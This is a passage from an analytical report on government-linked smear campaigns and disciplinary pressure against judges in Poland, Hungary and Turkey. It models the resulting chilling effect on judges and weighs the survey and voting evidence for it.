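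Smear campaigns against judges tend to follow a sequence. Someone obtains material on the target, such as an old judgment, a personnel file or a photograph. An anonymous blog or a minor website publishes it. Larger outlets friendly to the government then repeat it, often citing the original publication so that they do not have to vouch for the content. Once the story has become a public controversy, officials comment on it, and finally someone files a formal complaint or demands that the judge resign. Some campaigns skip a step or change the order.

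### The Piebiak messages in Poland

In August 2019 the Polish news site Onet reported on messages between Łukasz Piebiak, the deputy justice minister responsible for the courts, and Emilia Szmydt, a pro-government activist who attacked judges on Twitter as "Little Emi". Her husband Tomasz was a judge who had worked at the ministry. Gielewska (2019) recounts in *State hate on judges* that Piebiak gave Szmydt personal information about judges, which she tweeted and passed on to friendly media. Szmydt told Onet that she had received ready-made documents from the ministry's "green folders", which hold judges' personal files. Her contacts thanked her with a statuette of a golden hussar. Piebiak resigned the day after the story appeared.

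One target was Krystian Markiewicz, who led the judges' association Iustitia and later co-wrote *Disciplinary Proceedings as an Instrument for Breaking the Rule of Law*. According to The Irish Times' *Poland's justice ministry allegedly used dirty tricks against reform blockers*, Onet reported that Piebiak and Szmydt had discussed using a dossier of unsubstantiated allegations to discredit and blackmail him. The dossier went to more than 2,000 people connected with Iustitia, and Piebiak reportedly gave Szmydt Markiewicz's private address. Other exchanges concerned extramarital affairs, and this material reached state television in May 2018. When Szmydt asked Piebiak whether he approved of the result, Piebiak reportedly answered that he was sending it "to the boss, to make him happy".

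Onet also described a WhatsApp group called "Kasta" (the Caste), whose members allegedly included judges loyal to the government and discussed how to intimidate the government's critics. Małgorzata Gersdorf, the president of the Supreme Court, confirmed that she had received obscene postcards in 2018, while she was resisting the government's attempt to retire her early. She had destroyed at least three of them and, until Onet's report, had no reason to think other judges might have sent them.

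### What the emails show and what officials deny

In June 2024 reporters from OKO.press and TVN24 published the contents of emails that prosecutors had secured years earlier. Rule of Law's *Hater Scandal* (2024) reports that on 5 July 2019 Przemysław Radzik, one of the two deputy disciplinary officers, sent Piebiak a draft decision opening proceedings against Żurek over an interview. Three days later Michał Lasota, the other deputy, sent Radzik a list, titled "Knur" ("boar"), of possible cases against Żurek. The list included his allowances, the tractor, his refusal to hear cases in a division his court president had moved him to against his will, and his statements about the court reforms. Radzik forwarded the list to Piebiak from a private account, and four minutes later Piebiak forwarded it to the private address of his minister, Ziobro.

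Later that month Piebiak suggested to Piotr Bugajski, the media adviser, that they should be "heating up the media on Żurek". Bugajski replied that he needed more information, because otherwise Żurek might look like a martyr, and recommended the allowances and the tractor as subjects. Both resembled what the anti-corruption bureau had found in its audit. It is unclear whether any articles resulted, since Onet published its first story within a month.

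These emails are strong evidence about Piebiak and the two deputies, whose job was to bring charges but who were supplying a politician with material for the press. The name they used for Żurek also makes it harder to believe the government's claim that it treated him neutrally.

The anonymous Twitter account KastaWatch published documents from the green folders. It was created in November 2018, after Szmydt had fallen out with the group, from a computer with an IP address belonging to the justice ministry. Data embedded in the account's photographs show that they were taken in a park near the ministry. This evidence links the account to the ministry's network and files but does not identify who ran it, which prosecutors were still trying to establish in June 2024.

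Ziobro denied knowing about his deputy's activities and said he had removed the judges involved as soon as he learned of them. The forwarded email shows that Piebiak wanted Ziobro to have the list, but not that Ziobro read it. "The boss" in the earlier message probably meant Ziobro, though a deputy trying to impress an activist might well exaggerate the minister's interest. Konrad Wytrykowski, a member of the Disciplinary Chamber, denied belonging to the WhatsApp group or coming up with the idea for the postcards.

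Two judges from the group, Arkadiusz Cichocki and Tomasz Szmydt, confirmed parts of the story in 2022 and testified to a parliamentary committee set up by the opposition. Szmydt has since fled to Belarus and Polish prosecutors are looking for him, which weakens him as a witness, but the emails are evidence independent of his testimony. By mid-2024 prosecutors had about 200,000 emails, mostly from Piebiak's private account, and had identified about 50 judges as victims. Prosecutors brought no charges while Law and Justice governed, but did so in 2026.

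### Hungary, August 2022

Polish officials had kept their part in the smear campaign there private, but in Hungary several officials joined one under their own names. It targeted two members of the National Judicial Council, fifteen judges who supervise the administration of the courts. Judges elect fourteen of the members, and the fifteenth is the president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. Since 2021 the president had been András Zs. Varga, whom the governing majority in parliament had elected despite the council's objections. By the summer of 2022 the council was in open conflict with Varga and with György Barna Senyei, the head of the National Office for the Judiciary, over how they appointed and seconded judges.

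On 14 August 2022 the Guardian quoted Csaba Vasvári, a Budapest judge and the council's spokesman, as saying that he and his colleagues had for years seen attempts to influence them from inside and outside the courts, and that political overreach came from all sides. He cited a conversation in which senior court officials and the main suspect in a bribery case discussed firing a judge or making her life at work uncomfortable. The article also reported that Varga's wife had obtained a senior post over a candidate with far more support from fellow judges. Vasvári did not comment on that appointment.

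The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that often criticised the government, collected and translated the response in *Smear Campaign Against a Hungarian Judge*:

- On 15 August *Magyar Nemzet*, a pro-government daily, ran an unsigned article about a passage that had disappeared from Vasvári's Wikipedia page. It concerned his work after the Budapest riots of 2006, when the Socialist Ferenc Gyurcsány was prime minister. The news site Origo repeated the story that day and called him "the judge of the Gyurcsány terror".
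- On 16 August the council protested.
- On 17 August *Magyar Nemzet* reprinted a post by an anonymous blog called Tűzfalcsoport, which mocked Vasvári for allegedly suing over 135 forints, about a third of a euro. A second unsigned article announced that the passage was back on Wikipedia.
- On 19 August the columnist Tamás Pilhál called him "a shameless blood judge" in the same paper.
- On 20 August Zsolt Bayer, a founding member of Fidesz, called him a bastard on his own blog and urged readers to sweep him off the bench. Several news sites reposted it.

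The events of 2006 were a legitimate subject, and a newspaper could fairly ask why a judge with Vasvári's record was now speaking for judicial independence. According to these articles, he had jailed people solely on the word of the police, and appeal judges overturned his detention orders. He sentenced a student, Dániel Dukán, to two and a half years in prison when the prosecution had asked for one year at most. Dukán said the police had beaten him, and the police said he had run into parked cars. An act of parliament cleared his name only in 2013.

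But *Magyar Nemzet* asked the question sixteen years later, on the day after an interview about something else. It also reprinted the Wikipedia passage while admitting that it contained errors. The passage said that the appeal court had overturned Dukán's verdict, but Dukán said that it had convicted him too. Pilhál's column was the most abusive of the newspaper pieces, but it also came closest to a reply. He wrote that the deputy minister in the bribery case had resigned at once and that no court had yet convicted anyone. He did not address Vasvári's complaint that court officials had discussed how to get rid of a judge.

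### Hungary, October to December 2022

In early October the council issued a formal warning to Senyei because he had classified the findings of an inquiry into that conversation. Later that month the US ambassador, David Pressman, received Vasvári and Tamás Matusik, the council member responsible for international relations, at the embassy. Pressman tweeted about the meeting and thanked them for an "informative discussion", as InsightHungary's *Pro-government media calls for the resignation of two judges* (2022) reported.

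The Helsinki Committee's second compilation, *Smear Campaign Against the Members of the National Judicial Council*, shows how quickly the story spread. On 28 October an anonymous blogger on Tűzfalcsoport asked whether Pressman had "called in" two Hungarian judges, and quoted an unnamed source who saw gross interference in the justice system. *Magyar Nemzet* and another site, Pesti Srácok, carried the story the same day. Pesti Srácok also reported that a man named István Tényi had already asked prosecutors, on the basis of the blog post, to investigate a suspected abuse of authority by an unknown perpetrator. His request is not known to have led to a charge.

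By 30 October public television had covered the meeting, and Origo and *Magyar Nemzet* had told both men to resign. Varga published his objections on the Kúria's website on 31 October. On 1 November Imre Vejkey, the Fidesz-allied chairman of parliament's justice committee, called the meeting interference in the Hungarian judiciary. Senyei questioned whether the meeting was lawful on 4 November, and on 9 November Gergely Gulyás, the minister heading Orbán's office, accused some council members of stretching the limits of their authority out of personal interest.

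The campaign involved more than 450 publications, according to Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2023). Many of the items were reprints. Vejkey's interview of 1 November, for example, appeared on Mandiner, Origo and two regional news sites on the same day. The total is therefore a better guide to how often Hungarians came across the story than to how many journalists looked into it.

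Some articles made a legal argument about diplomatic contacts, and others went back to 2006. Several sneered at Pressman for being gay. The website Kontra printed a presumably satirical "transcript" of a supposedly leaked recording in which he offers the judges another drink and a confidential recommendation on sentencing. Two years later, Magyar Nemzet's *Pressman's Disgraced Career* (2024) still listed the meeting first among his scandals.

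Smear campaigns also targeted judges from abroad. When the European Association of Judges sent a delegation to Hungary a few years earlier, a campaign portrayed its members as being paid by the financier George Soros, EAJ (2023) told the Council of Europe.

### Whether the embassy meeting was political

The critics mainly argued that an ambassador carries out his own government's policy. BudaPost, a review of the Hungarian press, quotes one commentator as saying that a diplomat, even from an allied country, "will always represent his own country's interests". Pressman had also openly criticised the Hungarian government. The critics asked Americans to imagine the Hungarian ambassador in Washington inviting US judges to discuss the state of American courts. The question is reasonable, and many Americans would probably dislike such a meeting.

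Varga also objected to the procedure. He wrote to the council's president that he knew of no decision authorising the two men to criticise Hungary's courts to a foreign official, and that she should have asked for authorisation herself. In *The President of the Curia's position on the NJC's statement* he accused the council of trying to cover up its members' behaviour. Citing data embedded in the council's statement, he claimed that Vasvári had edited it in his own defence, according to Telex's *The US Embassy in Budapest speaks out against state media's attack*. In mid-November Varga argued that the meeting had broken the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations, which requires embassies to conduct official business through the host country's foreign ministry unless the two sides agree on another ministry.

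The council responded by citing earlier contacts with diplomats, none of which had caused a comparable outcry. Hungary Today reported that Tünde Handó, Senyei's predecessor and an ally of the government, had met the US ambassador on 18 December 2018. Hungarian Politics' *Pro-government media demands judges be fired for meeting with US ambassador* (2022) adds that the council received the Dutch ambassador in November 2021, and that Matusik and Vasvári attended an Independence Day reception at the US embassy in 2019.

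These precedents refute the claim that judges may not meet ambassadors. They do not fully answer Varga's point about authorisation, because Handó headed her office and could speak for it on her own authority. But authorisation was a matter for the council, which discussed the meeting on 2 November and found no ethical offence. A lack of authorisation also does not explain several weeks of articles about riots in 2006.

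Varga was at least consistent about involving the foreign ministry. When he received Pressman himself on 16 November, the head of the ministry's North America department was present, according to Curia of Hungary's *The Ambassador of the United States of America to Hungary was received* (2022). Apparently nobody told Handó in 2018 that the convention required this, which casts doubt on whether it did.

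### Hungarian judges and the leaked list

Similar campaigns continued in the last year of Fidesz rule. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026), pro-government media attacked Matusik again in April 2025, when he refused to order the detention of a suspect in a large drug case. They suggested that he did so because of anti-government feelings. A higher court upheld his decision.

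In November 2025 someone leaked a database connected to an app of the opposition Tisza party. Pro-government media named judges who supposedly appeared in it and mentioned that the leak also contained their addresses and phone numbers. Evidence that a judge was working for Tisza would have been newsworthy, because Hungarian judges may not join parties or engage in political activity, but downloading an app is much weaker evidence. The judges who spoke publicly said they had never registered.

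A month later, a Budapest judge temporarily banned the distribution of a special edition of a pro-government tabloid about Tisza's alleged tax plans. János Lázár, the construction minister, called her a "TISZA judge", and Máté Kocsis, who led the Fidesz group in parliament, said that her name and address matched an entry in the leaked list. In January 2026 a private individual reported her to the police for abuse of office. The president of her court investigated and confirmed that she had not registered for the app.

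### Turkey: the nine judges in the Atalay case

In May 2023 voters in the province of Hatay elected Can Atalay, a candidate of the small Workers' Party, to the Turkish parliament. He was serving eighteen years in prison for allegedly helping an attempt to overthrow the government during the Gezi Park protests of 2013. On 25 October nine members of the Constitutional Court ruled that his imprisonment violated his rights to liberty and to hold elected office, and ordered a lower court to release him. The lower court passed the case to the Court of Cassation instead.

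On 8 November a criminal chamber of the Court of Cassation refused to comply. It also filed a criminal complaint against the Constitutional Court judges who had voted for Atalay, accusing them of violating the constitution and exceeding their powers, according to Duvar English's *Top Turkish appeals court files criminal complaint against Constitutional Court justices*. The chamber's members complained that the Constitutional Court had made itself a super court of appeal and had threatened them by accusing them of neglecting their duty.

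Turkey's constitution makes the Constitutional Court's decisions final and binding on other courts. Even some people in Erdoğan's party thought the Court of Cassation had gone too far. Şamil Tayyar, a former member of parliament for the party, said that people may criticise a Constitutional Court decision and think it wrong, but may not disobey it.

The pro-government daily Yeni Şafak and the television channel A Haber published pictures of the nine judges with their names in bold type. In headlines, they asked who the nine were and said their decision had "paved the way for FETÖ and PKK", meaning the Gülen movement and the Kurdistan Workers' Party, both of which Turkey treats as terrorist organisations. Duvar English's *Union of Turkish Bar Associations files complaint against pro-gov’t outlets* (2023) describes the coverage. Turkey's bar associations filed a complaint of their own over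 it on 13 November.

That headline was more dangerous in Turkey than "blood judge" was in Hungary, because the Turkish authorities had detained two members of the same court in 2016 for suspected links to the Gülen movement, despite their immunity.

President Erdoğan backed the Court of Cassation on 10 November. Toksabay, in *Erdogan criticises top Turkey court, stoking judicial crisis*, quotes him as saying the Constitutional Court had "made many mistakes in a row". He told members of his party to support the challenge, and said later that day the dispute showed the need for a new constitution.

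The Constitutional Court itself had to authorise any investigation, with at least ten of its fifteen members present and the accused excluded. Because the complaint accused nine members, only six could take part, too few for a decision. A complaint against five would have left the required ten. No prosecution of the nine is known to have followed.

The ruling for which the newspapers had attacked the nine judges did not free Atalay. The Constitutional Court found in his favour a second time in December 2023, but the Court of Cassation again refused to comply. In January 2024 parliament stripped him of his seat while he was still in prison. The nine judges kept their posts.

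### Which steps each campaign contained

| Step | Poland, 2018–19 | Hungary, August 2022 | Hungary, October–December 2022 | Turkey, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Ministry files, disciplinary papers, private gossip | Rulings from 2006 | The ambassador's tweet | The judges' votes |
| Anonymous or minor outlet | "Little Emi", KastaWatch | Unsigned article, then a blog | Blog post | None known |
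| Larger friendly media | State television | Magyar Nemzet, Origo | More than 450 publications | Yeni Şafak, A Haber |
| Officials | Took part in private | None known in the first week | Kúria president, head of the courts office, a minister | President, justice minister |
| Complaint or call to go | Disciplinary cases against Żurek | Blogger's call to remove him | Report to prosecutors, calls to resign | Criminal complaint by another court |

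Only the Polish campaign needed secret material. The Hungarian and Turkish campaigns used publicly available information, so better protection of personnel files would not have prevented them. Publishing the material first through an anonymous outlet also seems to matter less where officials are willing to attack judges openly, as the Turkish campaign apparently did not use such an outlet.

### Telling a smear from harsh criticism

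Judges hold power over other people, and newspapers should be free to attack their decisions, even rudely. Senyei relied on this principle when the council asked him to defend Vasvári and Matusik. He argued that council members who speak in public become public figures and must tolerate more criticism than judges deciding cases. Matusik cited an opinion of the CCJE, the Council of Europe's advisory body of judges, that a judge who speaks for a judicial council deserves more protection than usual.

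Senyei's distinction is sensible, but it does not fit much of what the newspapers printed. They attacked Vasvári's criminal judgments, and Vejkey said he would object if either man heard one of his cases, especially one about Christian values. These were attacks on the two men as judges, and on Senyei's own reasoning they were entitled to stronger protection in that role.

*Magyar Nemzet* claimed that it had criticised Vasvári's professional work and not his person. This was true of parts of its first article. A useful test is whether a publication deals with what the official decided or said. A columnist who writes that the Constitutional Court misread the constitution in Atalay's case and should be ashamed of itself is criticising a decision. Naming the nine judges is ordinary reporting too, as newspapers routinely report how top-court judges voted. The trouble with the Turkish coverage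 was that it accompanied the judges' names and faces with the claim that they had helped terrorists.

Whether a story is true matters, but a true story can still be part of a smear campaign. Żurek may have owed tax on his tractor, and a reporter who discovered this independently could fairly have published it. The same story becomes part of a smear when disciplinary officers collect it for a deputy minister who wants to stir up media coverage. Readers would see no difference between the two articles. Poles learned where such material came from only because Szmydt changed sides and somebody kept the emails.

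Without leaked emails, outsiders can only infer coordination from what is published. Unsigned articles, identical wording across several outlets and old material that resurfaces the day after an interview all suggest it, though small news sites also reprint one another to save money. It is harder to excuse publishing private details that have no bearing on whether a ruling was right, such as a judge's home address or love life.

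Courts can rule against smears in extreme cases, but slowly. In 2018 the pro-government magazine *Figyelő* printed a list of 200 academics and activists whom it called Soros's mercenaries. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Victory against Figyelő* reports that 34 of them sued and that, years later, a Budapest court held that the list was unacceptable and capable of spreading fear. Most of those who sued were not public figures, so a judge with a public role might find it harder to win.

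### Threats

The evidence of threats is patchy. Żurek had already reported threats when he asked for his financial declaration to stay offline. The postcards Gersdorf received were abusive and, if Onet's account is right, came from people inside the campaign. In Turkey, the side that filed the criminal complaint also reported threats. The judges of the Court of Cassation said that terrorist groups and their members constantly threatened them.

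A particular threat can rarely be linked to a particular article, because people who threaten judges are usually anonymous and well-known judges receive hostile letters even in quiet years. The disclosure of personal details is easier to trace. Piebiak reportedly gave Markiewicz's address to an activist who wanted to harm him, and the Hungarian media told their readers that a leaked file contained judges' addresses and phone numbers. The judges could not make that information private again, even if nobody ever came to their homes.

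## How cases against a few officials change the conduct of the rest

Poland's Disciplinary Chamber suspended far too few judges for their absence alone to change how Polish courts rule. But a few cases can have a wide effect if the remaining judges hear about them and become careful. In this chilling effect, people change their conduct because they fear being targeted next.

### The chilling effect as a decision under risk

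Suppose that an official has to decide whether to rule against the government. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that the authorities will target her if she does, and L the loss she would then suffer in pay, work and peace of mind. Colleagues or a professional association might cover a share s of that loss. Let b be the value she places on acting freely, on the same scale as L. She yields when

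p × L × (1 − s) > b

Suppose L = 100, b = 10 and nobody offers support, so s = 0. At first she puts the risk at 0.02. Her expected loss is 2, which is below 10, so she rules as she thinks right. Then she reads that a colleague has lost his work and part of his pay over a similar ruling, and she raises her estimate of the risk to 0.15. Her expected loss is now 15, and she yields. If her association promises to cover half of any loss, her expected loss falls to 7.5 and she rules as she thinks right. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real judges.

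Officials also differ in how much they value acting freely. The table adds a timid colleague with b = 1 and a stubborn one with b = 20.

| Situation | Expected loss | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the publicised case | 2 | Yields | Holds | Holds |
| After it, without support | 15 | Yields | Yields | Holds |
| After it, with half the loss covered | 7.5 | Yields | Holds | Holds |

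Cases against a few officials change the conduct only of colleagues who are neither timid nor stubborn, because timid officials had already yielded before anyone brought a case and stubborn ones keep resisting.

The relevant risk is the one faced by judges who give this particular ruling. Six suspensions among 10,000 judges is a rate of 0.06 per cent, which would worry few people, but most Polish judges never had to rule on whether a colleague's appointment was lawful. If forty judges had done so (an invented number) and the Chamber suspended six of them, the next one would face a risk of 0.15, or 15 per cent, as in the example.

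The perceived risk also depends on which cases judges hear about. *Poland reforms under fire as pressure on judges mounts*, in The Irish Times, reported that 27 judges faced at least one investigation, according to a group that represents judges. Marcin Matczak, a law professor at Warsaw University, thought the number mattered less than "how conspicuous they are, and how public they are". A government that wants to frighten judges therefore has reason to target a well-known one.

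Fajdiga and Zagorc (2023), in *Freedom or Feardom of Expression of Judges?*, list other factors that strengthen or weaken the effect, and most of them fit the formula. Vague rules raise p, because a judge can't tell in advance what counts as an offence. The unpleasantness of proceedings and the cost of legal advice add to L even if she wins. Risk aversion fits less well, because the formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 like a certain loss of 10, and many people would fear the first much more. The formula therefore probably understates how readily officials yield to a small chance of something terrible, such as the prison sentences in Turkey.

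The formula also includes only two choices, but officials have more. Fajdiga and Zagorc point out that people who fear a sanction may keep quiet or just express themselves more mildly. Similarly, a judge could avoid the dangerous question by deciding a case on a narrow procedural point, or by delaying the case for a few months.

Some deterrence is useful. A judge who turns down a bribe because she fears getting caught is making the same calculation, where b is the bribe. Evidence that judges behave differently after disciplinary cases therefore does not show harm by itself, because the harm depends on what they have stopped doing.

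### What judges say in surveys

In early 2025 the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ, 2025) invited every professional judge in 30 countries to take its regular survey on judicial independence, which was anonymous and online, and 19,136 did. One item asked whether disciplinary or other official action over one of their decisions, threatened or actually taken, had "affected" them in the last three years. On average across countries, 5 per cent agreed, compared with 4 per cent in 2022. The share was highest in Ukraine, at 39 per cent, followed by Moldova at 12 per cent.

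The survey has no figure for Poland because ENCJ works through national judicial councils, and Poland's council has been outside the network since a 2021 decision by the network's general assembly. Turkey did not take part either. The survey therefore does not cover the two countries where the authorities did the most to individual judges.

Hungary did take part, and the 1,031 Hungarian judges who responded rated the independence of their country's judges at 7.0 out of 10, down from 8.1 in 2022. Thirty per cent believed someone had broken the rules on allocating cases to influence an outcome. Only 20 per cent felt the government respected their independence, while 79 per cent felt the parties in their cases did. The share who thought their judicial council had suitable means of defending independence fell from 35 to 25 per cent.

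These answers cover the period of the press campaigns against the council members Csaba Vasvári and Tamás Matusik, and they fit the idea that the attacks unsettled other judges. But they do not show that anyone ruled differently. On the question closest to fear of the press, 38 per cent of respondents in Hungary said that "actual, or anticipated" media coverage had improperly influenced judges' decisions, twice the European average of 19 per cent. The figure was higher in Croatia (51 per cent), Slovakia (47) and Greece (40), so a smear campaign is not the only possible cause.

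The item about disciplinary action is also ambiguous. A judge who faced a charge but carried on as before could reasonably say that it had affected her. If another judge read about her case and then avoided a sensitive ruling, he could honestly answer no because nobody had threatened him.

People are also reluctant to admit giving in to pressure. Judges rated their own independence at 9.0 on average and that of judges in general at 8.4, and ENCJ suspects some self-serving bias. Fear could distort the answers further, because in some countries court presidents passed on the invitation, and judges who distrusted their court president might not have believed the promise of anonymity.

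### The Miasto Łowicz case

Two Polish judges asked the EU Court of Justice in August and September 2018 whether the new disciplinary system was compatible with judicial independence. Ewa Maciejewska, a judge in Łódź, was hearing the town of Łowicz's claim for money from the state treasury. Igor Tuleya was trying men who had cooperated with investigators and hoped for lighter sentences. Both feared they could face disciplinary proceedings if they ruled in a way the authorities disliked.

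The deputy disciplinary officers then asked both judges to explain why they had sent these questions, treating the references as a possible abuse of their judicial role. Other judges had similar experiences, and Amnesty International's *Poland* (2019) has a section on judges targeted for turning to the EU Court.

In its *Miasto Łowicz* judgment of March 2020, the EU Court declined to answer the judges' questions because neither lawsuit depended on the disciplinary rules. But it added that a state may not expose judges to discipline for sending it questions, because even the prospect of such proceedings was liable to undermine their freedom to ask.

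The Strasbourg court had reasoned in much the same way in *Wille v. Liechtenstein*, its first free-speech case about a judge. The Prince of Liechtenstein had told a court president in a private letter that he would not reappoint him because of a view the judge had expressed about the constitution. As Fajdiga and Zagorc recount, the court found that the announcement alone had a chilling effect, since it was likely to discourage the judge from making such statements again. In Żurek's case, the court also accepted that measures against one judge discourage others.

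These judgments set a sensible legal standard, because a judge should not have to prove that her colleagues became frightened before a court will protect her. They are weaker as evidence about behaviour, because both courts predicted how judges would react and did not count how many had.

The available account of Polish references to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg suggests that the new disciplinary system gave judges a reason to send questions as well as a reason to be afraid. The Law Society of Ireland's *Pressure must not ease on Poland despite humanitarian crisis* quotes the Warsaw lawyer Mikołaj Pietrzak as saying that Polish civil and criminal courts had sent very few questions there until 2016. That changed in 2018, when judges realised that they needed EU law to defend their own right to a fair disciplinary hearing. Nobody knows how many other judges drafted questions but did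 not send them.

### Rulings before and after political change

Votes are better evidence than opinions about independence, because they are what a government would be trying to change. The most detailed study of votes, *Judicial transformation* (Dalla Pellegrina, Kantorowicz and colleagues, 2025), covers 10,389 votes that judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal cast between January 2003 and October 2023. It codes whether each vote supported the government of the day, and compares how the votes of judges chosen by different parties changed after Law and Justice won the October 2015 election.

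After the election, the party's appointees became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote for the government, relative to the other judges. Those appointed after the election accounted for the shift, while those appointed before it showed no significant change. On this evidence, the government got a friendlier tribunal by choosing new judges and did not need to frighten the existing ones.

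That is a reason not to assume that fear explains every change in a court, but it is little evidence about the effect of disciplinary cases. The officers who pursued Tuleya had no authority over the tribunal's judges. Those judges serve nine-year terms, so anyone whom Law and Justice appointed during its first period in government, from 2005 to 2007, would have left by about the end of 2016. The comparison between the party's earlier and later appointees therefore probably rests on few votes after the election. The tribunal's new leadership also kept some older judges off cases, which left researchers no votes from them to count in those cases. A panel of the party's appointees removed three of them from full-bench hearings, and the new president put her deputy, Stanisław Biernat, on compulsory leave until his term ended.

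The Turkish evidence has similar gaps. Varol, Dalla Pellegrina and Garoupa studied a random sample of 200 cases that Turkey's Constitutional Court decided between 2007 and 2014, before and after a 2010 reform of the judiciary. They found that the court's ideological position became increasingly conservative, but they found no statistically significant change in outcomes. Their data end two years before the mass arrests of 2016.

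Garoupa and Spruk (2025), in *Populist constitutional backsliding and judicial independence*, instead used country-level ratings to study the same Turkish reform. Their synthetic control method compares Turkey after the reform with a combination of other countries chosen to resemble Turkey before it. The method suits a question about one country, but the outcomes are scores for the judiciary as a whole. One of the scores in the 2024 version of the paper records whether the government purged judges, so it would fall after a mass dismissal even if every remaining judge ruled as before.

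Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *The varying effect of court-curbing*, applied the method to Hungary and Poland and addressed individual pressure more directly. The article separates formal changes to the courts from informal ones, which include removing or threatening judges in breach of the constitution. It found that judicial independence eroded much more where governments relied mainly on informal changes. This suggests that personal threats may matter, but the informal category also includes removals, which don't work through fear.

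No study seems to have measured how ordinary judges in Poland or Turkey ruled before and after a colleague's disciplinary case, so the size of the chilling effect on rulings there is unknown.

### Judges who became more outspoken

Some targeted judges spoke out publicly anyway. Judge Zabłudowska wrote from her own experience in Euronews (2019) that the disciplinary officers aimed to scare judges and discourage them from taking a stand. She found it "both comforting and alarming" that many colleagues had been through the same thing.

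Action against some judges did not stop others from resisting. Rule of Law's *Judges under fire* counted 43 judges whom disciplinary officers or prosecutors targeted by the end of 2019, and reported that judges remained defiant. In January 2020, with Juszczyszyn already facing charges, 59 Supreme Court judges adopted their resolution on appointments made through the reformed National Council. Maciej Ferek gave his three rulings in 2021, more than a year after the Chamber suspended Juszczyszyn. In Turkey, the Constitutional Court ruled for Can Atalay a second time after another court filed a criminal complaint against nine Constitutional Court judges.

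*Poland's Judicial Reform Before the European Courts* argues that this defiance by Polish judges was a key factor in how quickly the European courts developed their case law on judicial independence. If every Polish judge had yielded, far fewer cases would have reached Luxembourg or Strasbourg.

The model can accommodate these judges. Some had a high b from the start. For a judge who is already suspended, one more interview adds little to the loss, and public support may raise both s and b. But if researchers infer a low b from silence and a high b from defiance, the formula can fit any outcome after the fact but cannot predict one. To test it, they would have to measure b and s before the case became public.

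Targeted judges are also the wrong group to study for the effect on everyone else. Fajdiga and Zagorc complain that lawyers have concentrated on a few vocal judges while many more stayed silent. A few dozen brave judges among 10,000 could speak out whether the chilling effect on the rest was strong or almost absent.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Gareth Jenkins, an analyst in Istanbul, said in a Reuters *Special Report* that for every case in which the Turkish government intervenes, judges in hundreds of others "learn their lesson". He may well be right, but the number would be very hard to check, because a court file usually records only the ruling a judge gave and not a bolder one she considered.

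Dismissals create a different problem, because they can change a court's rulings without changing the conduct of the judges who stay. If two of ten judges rule against the government and it replaces both with loyalists, all ten will then rule its way, although the other eight rule as they did before.

Turkey removed judges on a huge scale after the 2016 coup attempt. Rechters voor Rechters (2026), a Dutch judges' foundation, describes how the authorities quickly refilled the emptied courts. By 2020, at least 45 per cent of Turkey's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less, according to a Reuters calculation cited in RealClearWorld's *Erdogan's Judges Are Making a Mockery of Justice* (2020). A simple comparison of Turkish rulings before and after 2016 would therefore mostly compare rulings by different judges.

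Officials may also stay silent for reasons other than fear. The timid official in the table behaved the same way before and after the publicised case, although her later behaviour could be mistaken for a reaction to it. Some Polish judges agreed with the government's changes, and others thought that judges should stay out of public arguments, as professional standards generally advise. Fajdiga and Zagorc add inertia as another explanation. They report that scholars now rarely doubt that the chilling effect exists and disagree mainly about its strength, which is a fair position given how little anyone has measured.

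A better study could follow judges who sat in Olsztyn both before and after the Chamber suspended Juszczyszyn, and compare their rulings against public authorities with those of judges elsewhere. Poland introduced a system for assigning cases to judges at random, which the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (2019) covered in a report on judges' work. Where that system worked properly, one group is unlikely to have got easier cases than the other. Unaffected judges would be hard to find for the comparison, though, because Juszczyszyn's suspension was national news, so the study would probably understate the effect.

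## What colleagues and professional associations could do

An official who expects colleagues to cover part of any loss has less to fear from defying the government. Polish judges had two associations that could offer this kind of help, and both existed before Law and Justice came to power in 2015.

Iustitia dates from 1990 and has about 3,500 members, roughly a third of the country's judges. According to Gyöngyi, in *The Role of Judicial Associations in Resisting Rule of Law Backsliding*, it has 32 branches and a team that monitors disciplinary cases. For years it acted much like a trade union, arguing mainly about pay and working conditions. Some members welcomed the government's first changes in 2016 because they hoped for promotion. That year Iustitia elected a more combative leadership under Krystian Markiewicz, and members who sided with the government left. Themis split from Iustitia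 in 2010 because some judges wanted a less bureaucratic body. It has only about 180 members, mostly from higher courts, and could react faster. Its president was Beata Morawiec, the Kraków judge whom prosecutors accused of corruption.

Judges who wanted to help a targeted colleague could sign a statement, provide lawyers and money, or refuse to sit with people involved in smearing them. They could also rule that a suspension was void, and judges who ran a court could refuse to enforce it.

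### Public statements and the march of January 2020

Rule of Law in Poland reported that 571 judges signed a statement to the Polish authorities in defence of Igor Tuleya. He still spent two years without work, but other judges considering a similar ruling could see that hundreds of colleagues were willing to sign in his defence.

When the Disciplinary Chamber lifted Józef Iwulski's immunity in July 2021, 74 Supreme Court judges responded with a legal argument, which the Dutch foundation Rechters voor Rechters (Judges for Judges) published in *Statements on suspension of Polish Supreme Court President*. They wrote that under the constitution only an independent court can lift a judge's immunity. In their view, the Disciplinary Chamber was not such a court, so the prosecutors' request was still pending. The argument came from senior judges, and other courts could use it. The signatories took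 some risk under the Muzzle Act, but a disciplinary officer would have found it much harder to charge all 74 than to charge one.

Iwulski's chamber was hearing lawsuits over whether certain people had lawfully become Supreme Court judges. In its statement, Iustitia claimed that those people wanted Iwulski gone so that they could take over the cases.

Some appeals had many more signatures. *Judicial resistance* (Bojarski, 2024) mentions one that almost 4,000 judges signed. Bojarski sat on the National Council of the Judiciary before parliament took over choosing its judicial members, and he openly favours the judges' resistance.

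In January 2020 judges also marched through Warsaw in their robes to protest against the Muzzle Act. About 30,000 people joined the March of a Thousand Robes, including judges from other European countries, but the act still became law. According to Rule of Law in Poland's *Judge Rutkiewicz of Elbląg suspended for applying EU law* (2021), Agnieszka Walkowiak, a government-appointed court president in Elbląg, had taken away judges' robes so that they could not bring them to the march.

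### Legal defence and money

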